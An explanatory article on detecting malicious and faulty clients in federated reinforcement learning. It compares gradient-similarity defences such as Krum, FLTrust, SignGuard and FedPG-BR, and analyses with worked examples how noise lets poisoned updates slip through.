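# Detecting malicious and faulty clients in federated reinforcement learning by comparing their gradients

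## How clients train a shared policy, and how one can spoil it

Federated reinforcement learning lets several machines or organisations train one decision-making program without pooling the experience it learns from. Each participant, or client, gathers its own experience, works out how the program should change, and sends that proposed change to a central server. The server merges the proposals and sends the new version back. A fleet of robots can learn to navigate this way without revealing the layout of anyone's workplace. In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out that hospitals are another candidate, because each has too few admission records to learn much alone and privacy rules stop them from sharing.

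Because clients keep their experience private, the server receives only their gradients and cannot check directly whether a gradient is sound. It can, however, compare the gradients with each other and treat as suspect any that differ from the rest.

### Policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A client acts in a world called the environment, which is in some state at each step. The client takes an action, the state changes, and the client receives a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation* has a fuller introduction.

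In *Beyond Easy Clients*, Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) train simulated wheeled robots to reach a goal without a map. Each robot reads 120 distances from a laser scanner, along with its speeds and the distance and angle to the goal. Each action sets the robot's forward speed and turning rate. Reaching the goal adds 200 to the reward, a collision subtracts 40, and smaller terms reward progress toward the goal.

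A policy is the rule that picks actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, a list of numbers written θ. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Its return R(τ) is the total reward collected, usually with a reward t steps into the run multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count less. The goal is to find the θ with the highest expected return, J(θ).

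### The policy gradient

To improve θ, a client needs the gradient of J, the direction in parameter space in which expected return rises fastest. It cannot compute this exactly, because it does not know the equations that govern its environment. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to estimate it from experience alone. In the form that Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, give for the federated case, client k runs the current policy for B trajectories and computes

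$$g_k=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)\Big]\Big[R(\tau^i)-b\Big]$$

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The first bracket is the direction that would make the actions of trajectory i more probable. It involves only the policy, which the client knows, and not how the environment works. The second bracket sets the size and sign of the step in that direction, so those actions become more likely if the return was above the baseline b and less likely if it was below. Dividing by B averages over the trajectories.

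Williams called the method REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the characteristic eligibility is the first bracket, and the offset reinforcement is the second. He proved that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true gradient. A constant baseline is used to reduce the scatter of the estimates and doesn't change their average. The average return is a common choice of baseline.

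### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters θ to all K clients, or to a selection of them.
2. Each client runs this policy in its own environment and records B trajectories.
3. Each client computes its update, here the policy gradient g_k, and sends it to the server. The trajectories stay where they are.
4. The server combines the updates and takes a step of size η in the resulting direction.

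The simplest way to combine them is the plain average, which the literature calls FedAvg:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k$$

Some systems let clients train for longer between messages to the server. In the robot fleet of Tun and colleagues, each client trains for 300,000 time steps and then sends its new parameters instead of a gradient. The server averages the parameters, which is equivalent to averaging the changes from the common starting point. An update can therefore be either a gradient or a change in parameters. A change in parameters reflects many local steps, during which the clients' policies can drift apart.

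### What one bad update does to an average

Suppose five clients train a policy with only two parameters. Four are honest and send the updates (1.0, 0.4), (0.8, 0.6), (1.2, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.5). Their average is (1.0, 0.5), which is the step the server should take. The fifth client sends (−9.0, −4.5). This changes the average to (−1.0, −0.5), so the server takes a step of the same size in the opposite direction.

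A single client can make the average equal any vector U by sending KU minus the sum of the other clients' updates, where K is the number of clients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for distributed supervised learning, and their result covers every weighted sum with fixed nonzero weights. The proof is one line of algebra that doesn't depend on the data or the loss, so it also applies to policy gradients. The server could give the client sending this update a weight of zero, but it would first have to know which client that is.

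The attack in the example is crude, since the false update is nine times as long as a typical honest one. If the fifth client had to keep to an honest length and sent (−1.0, −0.5), the average would be (0.6, 0.3), and the policy would still improve, but more slowly. When several clients attack together, each needs to exaggerate less. Fan and colleagues ran ten clients, three of which computed their gradient correctly and then sent it multiplied by −2.5. If all ten gradients were equal, the seven honest clients would contribute 7 units forwards and the other three 7.5 units backwards, so the policy would get slightly worse instead of improving.

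In their tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated locomotion task, three such clients made two standard policy-gradient methods do worse than a single client training alone. Three clients that sent random vectors had the same effect. Three clients that ignored the policy, acted at random and computed gradients from the resulting data did the most damage, and neither method learned at all with them in the group.

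Even one client that is faulty rather than malicious can noticeably harm the shared policy. Tun and colleagues replaced the actions of one robot in eight with random ones, to imitate a fault such as a failed wheel motor. Under plain averaging, the shared policy's mean success rate across five layouts fell from 68.7% to 55.0%. The rate barely changed in an arena with no obstacles (99.2% to 99.0%) but fell from 61.4% to 33.6% in a dense grid of pillars. Part of the drop in the grid probably occurred because the broken robot was one of only two that trained there, so the group also lost half of its good experience of that layout.

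### Moving data and noisy gradients

Most research on defending federated training comes from supervised learning, where clients fit a model to stored examples such as labelled photographs. Applying those results to reinforcement learning is risky because it differs from supervised learning in two ways.

In reinforcement learning the policy generates the data, so every server update changes what the clients experience next, whereas in supervised learning a client's photographs stay the same as the model changes. For a method like REINFORCE, clients have to collect fresh trajectories after every gradient step, as Stanford's lecture slides *Policy Gradients* (2026) stress. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learning methods for mobile networks, describes this as a moving target that classical federated analyses miss because they typically assume each client's data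 distribution is fixed. A bad update can also affect the data used for later ones. If it teaches the robots to drive into walls, even the honest ones will spend the next round gathering experience of walls. The server also can't use an honest update from round 5 to judge updates in round 50.

The other difference is that the gradients are noisy. The Stanford slides give the example of a simulated humanoid that earns reward for forward speed. In a handful of early trajectories, it falls backwards, falls forwards, stands still, or takes a small step and then falls backwards. The gradient from this batch encourages falling forwards and discourages the step, even though the step is a start towards walking. REINFORCE raises or lowers the probability of all the actions in a trajectory together, so it discourages a good action in a bad run.

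A toy example shows how noisy an honest client's gradient can be. A policy with one parameter chooses between two levers with equal probability. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the right lever with probability 0.4; otherwise the reward is zero. With the logistic policy that Williams uses as an example, the true gradient is 0.05 in favour of the left lever. After a single pull with no baseline, an honest client computes +0.5 with probability 0.3, −0.5 with probability 0.2, and zero the rest of the time, so its estimate is never right. Even after 100 pulls, about 7% of honest clients would propose a move towards the worse lever. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5, the average reward, cuts that share to under 2%. Real tasks have thousands of parameters and long trajectories, and each trajectory takes time on a real machine.

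Fan and colleagues assume that the noise is bounded, so the gradient from any one trajectory lies within a distance σ of the true gradient. Averaging over B trajectories shrinks the typical error in proportion to 1/√B, so a client needs four times as many trajectories to halve it. A false update is easier to detect when the honest ones vary less. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, make the same point about Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of actions instead of following a policy gradient. They note that early in training, chance alone may make honest clients look quite different from one another to the server, and adversaries can exploit that.

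### Four kinds of odd participant

An update can look out of place for at least four reasons, and they call for different responses.

- A faulty client follows the protocol as far as its broken hardware or software allows. The robot with the failed wheel motor is one: it keeps training and reporting, but the motion it carries out is not the action its policy chose.
- A client that falsifies its update sends something other than what its experience supports, such as noise, a reversed gradient, or a vector built to slip past a particular defence. Fang and colleagues call this model poisoning.
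- A client with corrupted experience or rewards does its sums correctly on bad data. An attacker may have tampered with the trajectories, which goes by the name of data poisoning, or the records may simply be wrong, as clinical records sometimes are.
- An honest client in an unusual environment has nothing wrong with it. Its update differs because its surroundings do.

The last of these is easy to lose by mistake. In Tun and colleagues' fleet of eight robots, four trained in an empty arena, two among randomly placed pillars and two in a pillar grid. A rule that favored the largest group of similar updates might well favor those from the empty arena. But of the three training layouts, the averaged policy performs worst in the grid, so updates from the robots there can improve it most.

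The categories describe causes, which the server cannot observe because it receives only vectors. Papers also classify the same behaviour differently. Fan and colleagues use random actions to simulate hardware failure, while Fang and colleagues list them among the attacks. Researchers often avoid the question of motive by using the term "Byzantine client", from distributed computing, for a client that may send anything, whether through a fault or on purpose. The term covers faults, falsified updates and corrupted experience. It should exclude an honest client in an unusual place, but this distinction has not always been clear. Blanchard and colleagues name biases in how data are distributed among the participants as one possible cause of Byzantine failure.

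### What the attacker may know and do

Most work on defences assumes that the server is trustworthy and that Byzantine clients make up a fraction α of the total, with α below one half. A defence that relies on comparison can hardly do without this limit, since a colluding majority could agree on a false update and make the honest clients look like the outliers. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server does not know whether any Byzantine clients exist and cannot track its past dealings with any client, and that a Byzantine client need not misbehave in every round. In their setting, all clients work in separate copies of the same environment, which rules out honest clients whose updates look unusual because their environments differ.

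Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. Blanchard and colleagues, and later Maity and Mitra, assume the worst case, in which Byzantine clients see everyone's data or updates, know the server's rule for combining them, and collude. Fang and colleagues call this full knowledge and distinguish it from partial knowledge, where the attacker knows the rule but sees only the updates of the clients it controls. An attacker needs full knowledge to steer an average exactly, because it has to subtract the sum of everyone else's updates. But when all clients share the same kind of environment, partial knowledge may be nearly as good. The attacker can run the policy honestly on the clients it controls and average their gradients to estimate what the honest clients will send.

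## What the similarity of two policy gradients can show

To detect bad updates by comparing them, a server needs a measure of similarity and something to compare each update with. Researchers developed most of the options between 2017 and 2021 for supervised learning, mainly image classification. Policy gradients are harder to compare because those from two honest clients may be very different.

### Four measures of agreement

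The Euclidean distance between two updates is ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖, where ‖·‖, the norm, is the length of a vector. Cosine similarity ignores length and depends only on the angle between the updates:

$$\cos(g_i,g_j)=\frac{\langle g_i,g_j\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

The numerator of the cosine is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. The cosine is 1 for updates that point in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates that point in opposite directions. A server can also compare only the norms, or count the coordinates on which two updates have the same sign.

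These measures can disagree even in two dimensions. Take an honest update (1.0, 0.2), whose length is 1.02, and compare four others with it:

| Other update | Distance | Cosine | Length | Matching signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.0, 0.6), tripled | 2.04 | 1.00 | 3.06 | 2 of 2 |
| (−0.1, −0.02), tiny and reversed | 1.12 | −1.00 | 0.10 | 0 of 2 |
| (0.9, −0.1), slightly tilted | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1 of 2 |
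| (0.2, 1.0), turned by 67° | 1.13 | 0.38 | 1.02 | 2 of 2 |

The tiny reversed update is closer in distance to the honest update than the tripled update is, although it points in the opposite direction. The tripled update has a perfect cosine similarity to the honest one, although it would have three times the normal effect on an average. The last update has the same length as the honest one, and its components have the same signs, but it points in a quite different direction.

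An attacker can exploit any property the server doesn't check. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) describes poisoned models that differ from honest ones mainly in angle, others that differ mainly in length, and stealthy ones that differ little in either.

If clients send new parameters instead of gradients, the server should subtract the starting parameters before it computes cosine similarity. Suppose two clients start from (100, 100) and move in opposite directions, by (1.0, 0.2) and (−1.0, −0.2). The cosine between their changes is −1, but the cosine between their new parameters is above 0.9999. Euclidean distance doesn't have this problem, because the common starting point cancels.

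### What to compare an update with

A server without a trusted vector can compare every pair of updates. Blanchard and colleagues did this in 2017 with a rule called Krum. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the K − f − 2 closest other updates, where f is the number of Byzantine clients the rule is meant to tolerate. It then takes the update with the lowest total as its step and discards the rest.

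Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to only the closest other updates, because two colluding clients could defeat a sum over all of them. One would send a vector so far away that it pulls the average of all the updates away from the honest ones. The other would send that average, which has the smallest possible sum of squared distances, so the server would pick it.

Krum discards all but one update, which wastes most of the honest clients' experience. Practitioners therefore often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues gave the first proof of its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), along with tighter bounds for Krum.

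Another approach, FLAME, clusters the clients' models by cosine similarity and keeps only the majority cluster. Nguyen and colleagues designed it against backdoors, which make a model behave normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. The server also shrinks any update longer than the median to the median length, then adds random noise to remove what remains of a backdoor. *FLAIRS* (2023), a hardware design for FLAME, runs the shrinking step in parallel with the clustering.

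The clustering method doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. If the server always formed three clusters, an attacker could plant three different backdoors, and at least one would probably share a cluster with honest models. FLAME uses clustering to remove the models that would do the most damage, and relies on clipping and noise to deal with those it misses.

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced SignGuard, which filters updates using both a median and clustering. The server keeps updates whose length is between 0.1 and 3 times the median length. Separately, it computes the shares of positive, negative and zero values in a random tenth of each update's coordinates, clusters the updates by those shares and keeps the largest cluster. It then clips the updates that pass both tests to the median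 length and averages them.

SignGuard uses the signs of gradient coordinates because distance and angle had failed against an attack that shifts every coordinate slightly away from the honest mean. The SignGuard paper proves that such an update can be closer to the mean than some honest updates, in both distance and cosine. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this attack cut accuracy under MultiKrum from 93.1% to 42.6%, while SignGuard kept it at 92.9%.

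SignGuard does worse when malicious clients simply reverse their gradients. The server then accepted 39% of the malicious updates and only 69% of the honest ones. In the network tested, about half the coordinates of an honest gradient are positive and half are negative, so reversing the gradient barely changes those proportions. Noisy policy gradients probably have the same balance, since noise pushes about as many coordinates up as down. When cosine similarity was added as a feature, the server accepted 10% of the reversed gradients.

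All these rules need most clients to be honest. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, avoid that requirement by giving the server a small clean dataset, often under 100 examples, from which it computes its own update g₀ in each round. Each client's trust score is the cosine cᵢ between its update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the weighted average:

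$$g=\frac{\sum_i \max(0,c_i)\,\dfrac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i}{\sum_i \max(0,c_i)}$$

If the honest update in the table were the server's own, FLTrust would give the four others weights of 1.00, 0, 0.95 and 0.38, and would remove the tripled update's extra length. On one version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4% with 60% of the clients malicious, which was as low as plain averaging achieved with no attack.

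This method requires the server to hold clean data. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, object that a server can hardly know how its clients' data are distributed, and that holding such data may defeat the privacy purpose of federated learning. In reinforcement learning, the server would need an environment instead of a dataset, and fresh trajectories whenever the policy changes. Fan and colleagues give their server its own copy of the environment, which is easy with a simulator but much harder when the environment is a real setting such as a hospital.

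FoolsGold, from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), takes the opposite approach and treats overly similar updates as a sign that clients are working together. It targets attackers who control many fake clients, called sybils. Sybils share one goal, so their gradients are more alike than those of honest clients, which hold different data. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the server computes cosine similarities from the clients' past updates and reduces the learning rate of clients whose updates are similar.

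Krum could therefore favor a tight group of updates that FoolsGold would down-weight. Which treatment is right depends on how much honest clients' updates differ from one another.

### How far apart honest policy gradients are

Suppose two honest clients run the same policy in identical environments. Client i sends gᵢ = g + eᵢ, where g is the true gradient and the errors eᵢ are independent. Let S be the squared norm of g, and let V be the total variance of a gradient estimated from one trajectory, meaning its average squared distance from g. Averaging over B trajectories reduces this variance to V/B.

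The inner product of the two estimates is

$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=S+\langle g,e_i\rangle+\langle g,e_j\rangle+\langle e_i,e_j\rangle$$

The errors are independent and average zero, so the last three terms average zero and the expected inner product is S. Each estimate has an expected squared length of S + V/B. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate expected cosine:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(g_i,g_j)]\approx\frac{S}{S+V/B}$$

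The approximation is good when the estimates have similar lengths, which tends to happen when the noise is spread over many dimensions. With S = 1 and V = 100, the expected cosine is about 0.09 for B = 10, 0.5 for B = 100 and 0.91 for B = 1,000. Two honest clients with ten trajectories each therefore send updates almost at right angles to each other.

If a malicious client computes an honest gradient and flips its sign, its expected cosine with an honest client is the negative of the expected cosine between two honest clients. At B = 10 the server has to tell 0.09 from −0.09. Its ability to do so depends on the size of the cosine's random fluctuations, which is roughly one over the square root of the effective dimension. The effective dimension is V² divided by the trace of Σ², where Σ is the covariance matrix of a one-trajectory gradient. It equals the number of parameters if the noise is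 spread evenly over them, and is close to 1 if nearly all the noise lies along a single direction.

With an effective dimension of 10,000, chance moves the cosine by about 0.01, and the flipped update is easy to spot. Chance moves it by about 0.2 when the effective dimension is 25, and nearly a third of honest pairs then have a negative cosine. A policy with a million parameters can still have a low effective dimension, so a large network doesn't guarantee that a flipped update will be easy to spot.

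A better reference vector helps, but only partly. If the server knew the true gradient exactly, the expected cosine between it and an honest update would be the square root of the earlier figure, or 0.30 instead of 0.09 at B = 10. With an effective dimension of 25 and noise of typical strength along the true gradient, the share of honest updates with a negative cosine would fall to about 6%. Reducing it further would require more trajectories, because the client's own noise remains.

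A server that estimates its reference from B₀ trajectories of its own gets an expected cosine of about

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{(S+V/B)(S+V/B_0)}}$$

If the clients use 1,000 trajectories and the server uses only ten, the similarity between an honest client's gradient and the server's is 0.29. A rule like FLTrust would then give honest clients low and erratic weights because the server's gradient was a poor estimate.

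Noise can also make Krum choose an attacker. Suppose that three of ten clients collude and all send −g, the reverse of the true gradient, with S = 1, V = 100 and B = 10. The average squared distance is 2V/B = 20 between two honest updates and 4S + V/B = 14 between an honest update and a colluder's, so honest updates are on average closer to the reversed gradient than to each other.

Krum scores each update by adding up its five smallest squared distances to other updates, and the server picks the update with the lowest score. If the distances are near their averages, a colluder scores 42, because two of its neighbours are identical to it and the other three are at a squared distance of 14. An honest client scores 82, from three colluders at 14 and two honest clients at 20, so the server picks the reversed gradient. With B = 100, a colluder scores 15 and an honest client 10, so the server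 picks an honest update.

Blanchard and colleagues' proof excludes such cases by requiring the noise to be small relative to the gradient. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates their condition as a limit on the ratio of variance to squared norm. In the notation used here, it is

$$2\left(K-f+\frac{f(K-f-2)+f^2(K-f-1)}{K-2f-2}\right)\frac{V}{B}<S$$

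For ten clients of which three are Byzantine, the factor in front of V/B is 83. With S = 1 and V = 100, each client would need more than 8,300 trajectories per round. Two honest gradients would then have an expected cosine of about 0.99. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may work well with far fewer trajectories, though the proof does not guarantee this. Fan and colleagues cite high variance as a reason defences from supervised learning fail on policy gradients, and they base their filter's threshold on the error bound σ.

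FoolsGold's rule of penalising clients that send similar gradients makes more sense when gradients are noisy. At B = 10, two clients that send nearly identical vectors stand out, since honest pairs have a cosine of about 0.09. At B = 1,000 in a shared environment, honest pairs reach 0.91, so the rule could penalise honest clients whose gradients are similar because they are accurate. Colluders can in any case disguise copies by adding a little separate noise to each.

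The expected cosine can also fall during training, because the true gradient shrinks near a good policy but the noise may not. If S falls from 1 to 0.01 and V stays at 100, the expected cosine between clients with 1,000 trajectories each falls from 0.91 to 0.09. A cosine threshold chosen in the first rounds may therefore reject most honest clients in the last rounds.

### Measured agreement

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how closely independent estimates of a single learner's gradient agree. They trained policies on simulated walking and hopping tasks using PPO and TRPO, two widely used policy-gradient algorithms. At several points in training, they froze the policy, estimated its gradient ten times from independent experience, and computed the average cosine similarity between the estimates. Ten honest clients running the same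 policy in copies of one environment would produce the same kind of data.

At the usual batch size of about 2,000 steps, the estimates agreed poorly with each other and with a near-exact gradient computed from ten million steps. Their correlation with the near-exact gradient was sometimes zero or negative. Agreement was worst on the humanoid, the hardest task, and declined as training went on, but the policies kept improving. A gradient that is only weakly related to the true one can still be useful over many rounds, so a server that rejects every update with a low cosine similarity may discard updates that help the policy learn.

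Ilyas and colleagues point out that the number of independent trajectories in a batch is much smaller than the number of steps, and falls during training. A batch of 2,000 steps holds 100 trajectories if the robot falls over after 20 steps, but only two if it stays up for 1,000. This may explain part of the decline. In the federated setting, B can likewise shrink as the policy improves, even if every client keeps collecting the same number of steps.

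Later measurements suggest that agreement depends on how clients estimate their gradients. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict returns and uses its predictions as a baseline. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) compared 30 gradient estimates on the Hopper task and found that a better value function raised the average cosine similarity between them. The increase was statistically significant after both 100,000 and 500,000 steps.

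*Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) measured the accuracy of the two parts of the PPO gradient separately, comparing each with a reference from ten million samples. The part that trains the policy was much less accurate than the part that trains the value function. If clients send both parts in one vector, high similarity may come mostly from the value function part and show little about the policy. More accurate gradients are also not necessarily more useful. In the same experiments, the settings that learned better on Reacher, a simulated arm task, had less accurate gradients.

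The most extensive comparison is in *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024), which covered 10,080 parameter settings and computed each estimate 100 times. It compared REINFORCE with PATHWISE, a method that obtains gradients by differentiating through the simulator. PATHWISE used one trajectory per estimate and REINFORCE used up to 1,000, yet PATHWISE consistently had a much higher cosine with the true gradient, in most cases close to 1. So low agreement isn't inevitable in reinforcement learning, but PATHWISE needs a simulator that clients can differentiate, which a robot in a warehouse doesn't have.

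### Testing the filters

The evidence for similarity filters is weaker than their published results suggest, even in supervised learning. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 defences for federated learning and identified six common pitfalls in how researchers had tested them:

- About 30% used only MNIST, on which models are hard to damage with or without a defence.
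- About half gave all clients data from the same distribution.
- About 40% used a slow-converging training method, which gives attackers more rounds to work in.
- Only 24% tested the setting with very many clients, of which a few take part in each round.
- About 40% relied on simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped signs.
- Only 4% reported results for individual clients, so an average could hide clients for whom the model worked badly.

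When three defences were retested, the results depended heavily on the dataset. One defence, the trimmed mean, drops the largest and smallest values of each coordinate before averaging. With a fifth of the clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

FLDetector, another defence, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients that stray from the prediction. It made no mistakes on MNIST or on a set of clothing images. On FEMNIST, which contains characters handwritten by thousands of people, it missed every malicious client. Khan and colleagues attribute this to honest updates differing more from one another on FEMNIST, which lets a malicious update fall among them. They also built an attack that keeps malicious updates close to FLDetector's predictions, and it evaded detection at least partly in all but one of their test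 settings.

Their experiments used images and text, not reinforcement learning, but the explanation should carry over, because noise makes honest policy gradients differ from one another just as varied handwriting does. The number of trajectories per client then matters as much as the choice of task when testing a filter. In the example with S = 1 and V = 100, honest updates would have a cosine of 0.91 in a test with 1,000 trajectories per client. In a robot fleet that can collect only ten per client each round, the same filter would have to work with honest updates whose cosine is 0.09.

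## Excluding clients whose gradients lie too far from the rest

Noise pushes honest clients' policy gradients apart, so a filter that compares them has to allow for some distance between them. One approach is to calculate the largest distance that noise could put between two honest clients' gradients, and to reject only gradients that lie further out. Fan and colleagues built FedPG-BR (Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience) on this principle. It was the first such filter with a convergence proof for reinforcement learning, and the proof holds when fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine.

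### The filtering rule

The server begins with K gradients and a radius that depends on the noise. It then works through five steps:

1. For each gradient, it counts how many of the K gradients lie within the radius, including the gradient itself. Those with a count above K/2 become candidates.
2. It averages the candidates. The candidate closest to this average becomes the reference vector.
3. It accepts every gradient within the radius of the reference vector.
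4. If it has accepted fewer than (1 − α)K gradients, it starts again from step 1 with a fallback radius of 2σ.
5. It averages the accepted gradients.

Colluders who make up less than half of the group can't create a candidate far from everyone else, because any set of more than K/2 neighbours includes at least one honest client.

In the earlier example, four of the five clients send honest updates close to (1.0, 0.5) and the fifth sends (−9.0, −4.5). With a radius of 0.5, each honest update has a count of four and the attacker's has a count of one. The four candidates average (1.0, 0.5). One client sent exactly that update, so it becomes the reference vector. The server accepts the four honest updates and takes the correct step.

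If the attacker sends (0.6, 0.3) instead, its update is 0.45 from the reference vector, so the server accepts it. The average becomes (0.92, 0.46), a slightly shorter step in the right direction. Noisier gradients would need a larger radius, but with a radius of 3, the server would accept even the reversed update (−1.0, −0.5).

Fan and colleagues adapted the rule from supervised learning. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) introduced the idea of looking for a vector with more than half of the others nearby. Its server also keeps a running average for each machine and permanently removes any machine whose average strays too far. Khanduri, Bulusu and colleagues (2019), in *Byzantine Resilient Non-Convex SVRG with Distributed Batch Gradient Computations*, dropped the running averages and judged each round separately, as FedPG-BR does. Their server uses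 any vector with enough neighbours within a set radius as its reference, then accepts every vector within twice that radius of it. Fan and colleagues instead chose the candidate nearest the average, aiming to make a single radius sufficient.

FedPG-BR tests only Euclidean distance, although later papers describe it differently. Fang and colleagues write that the server checks whether an update agrees with the median in direction and magnitude, but their appendix describes a distance. *When to Intervene?* (2026) likewise describes "directional and magnitude alignment" and then gives a distance threshold. The distance between an update u and a reference vector m does depend on both properties:

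$$\|u-m\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|m\|^2-2\,\|u\|\,\|m\|\cos(u,m)$$

But the server doesn't check the cosine separately, so it accepts an update in any direction if the lengths of u and m add up to less than the radius.

### Setting the radius

The radius depends on σ, the bound on the error of a gradient estimated from one trajectory. An average over B trajectories has the same bound, so the gradients of two honest clients are never more than 2σ apart, and 2σ is the fallback radius.

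Averaging usually brings honest gradients much closer together than that, so the server first tries a tighter radius:

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{V}{B}},\qquad V=2\log\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

The logarithm is natural, and V now denotes this logarithmic factor, not the variance of a one-trajectory gradient. The formula comes from a concentration inequality, which limits how often the average of many bounded errors can be large. The inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all honest gradients lie within σ√(V/B) of the true gradient. Two honest gradients could lie on opposite sides of the true gradient, so the radius is twice that distance.

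The convergence theorem requires δ to be at most 1/(5KB). With ten clients and the largest permitted δ, the radius is about 1.34σ at B = 48 trajectories per client and 0.47σ at B = 480. The radius grows slowly with the number of clients, reaching about 1.83σ for a thousand clients with 48 trajectories each. With ten clients and fewer than 20 trajectories each, the formula gives more than 2σ, so the rule meant to be tighter would be looser than the fallback.

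The radius is large because it has to include even the honest client whose gradient has, by chance, the largest error. A typical honest gradient has an error of at most about σ/√B. At B = 48, the tight rule allows an error 4.6 times as large, so attackers can send gradients that are further off than a typical honest one without being excluded.

### How far off an accepted gradient can be

Let r be half the radius, so r is σ√(V/B) under the tight rule and σ under the fallback. Both rules rely on every honest gradient lying within r of the true gradient. Fan and colleagues conclude that a Byzantine gradient can then pass only if it lies within 3r of the true gradient.

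Their argument starts by noting that each candidate has an honest gradient within 2r, so none is more than 3r from the true gradient. In the worst case they consider, every honest client sends the same vector at distance r from the true gradient, and every Byzantine client sends the same vector at distance 3r in the same direction. The candidates' average then lies (1 + 2α)r from the true gradient. Since this is less than 2r, the candidate nearest the average comes from an honest client. The reference vector therefore lies within r of the true gradient, and every gradient the server accepts lies within 3r of the true gradient.

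The argument covers only that arrangement, and colluders can do slightly better by sending different vectors. Suppose that gradients are single numbers, the true gradient is 0 and r = 1. Seven honest clients all send 1, and three colluders send 1.25, 3 and 3.25. Every gradient except 3.25 is a candidate. The candidates average 1.25, so the server uses the first colluder's gradient as the reference vector and accepts 3.25.

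Colluders can also get an honest client rejected. If six of seven honest clients send 1, the other sends −1, and the colluders send 1.22, 3 and 3, then the reference vector is 1.22 and −1 lies outside the radius.

FedPG-BR therefore doesn't strictly guarantee the 3σ limit or that every honest client passes, though Fan and colleagues state both. The distances alone give a limit of 5σ, because the reference vector can be up to 3σ from the true gradient and an accepted gradient can be up to 2σ from the reference vector. The wider acceptance radius of Khanduri and colleagues guarantees that every honest client passes, but it admits gradients up to 7σ from the true gradient. Both counterexamples need nearly all the honest errors to be large and to point the same way, which is unlikely, so 3σ is still a reasonable working figure.

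An accepted gradient can point the wrong way even if it lies within 3σ of the true gradient. If it equals g + e, where g is the true gradient and e is the error, its inner product with g is ‖g‖² + ⟨g, e⟩, which can be negative whenever e is longer than g. So if the true gradient is shorter than 3σ, an attacker may be able to send a gradient that opposes it and still have it accepted.

In the earlier example, the true gradient had length 1 and the variance of a one-trajectory gradient was 100, so σ must be at least 10. With ten clients and 1,000 trajectories each, the tight radius is 0.33σ, or at least 3.3. A reversed gradient is 2 away from the true one, so it passes easily. The server would need about 7,100 trajectories per client to be sure of rejecting it, even with a reference vector within r of the true gradient. This is close to the 8,300 that Krum's proof requires in the same example.

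The server averages all the gradients it accepts, so honest gradients limit the damage from malicious ones. If three of ten accepted gradients each differ from the true gradient by 3r in the same direction, they shift the average by 0.9r. Ignoring noise in the honest gradients, this shift can reverse the server's step only if the true gradient is shorter than 0.9r. Attackers therefore have the best chance of reversing a step late in training, when the true gradient has shrunk.

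### The server's own steps

After filtering, the server takes several gradient steps before it contacts the clients again, using trajectories it gathers in its own copy of the environment. The method comes from stochastically controlled stochastic gradient (SCSG), a supervised learning technique that reuses one accurate gradient over several steps that each need little computation.

Let θ₀ be the parameters at the start of the round and μ the average of the accepted gradients, which estimates the gradient at θ₀. After n steps the parameters are θₙ and the gradient has changed. The server runs the current policy for a small number b of trajectories and uses them to estimate only the change:

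$$v_n=\mu+\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big[g(\tau_j\mid\theta_n)-\omega(\tau_j)\,g(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)\Big],\qquad \theta_{n+1}=\theta_n+\eta\,v_n$$

Here g(τ | θ) is the policy gradient estimated from trajectory τ at parameters θ. Both terms in the bracket use the same trajectory, so much of their noise cancels when θₙ is close to θ₀. On the first step θₙ equals θ₀, so the bracket is zero and the server moves exactly along μ.

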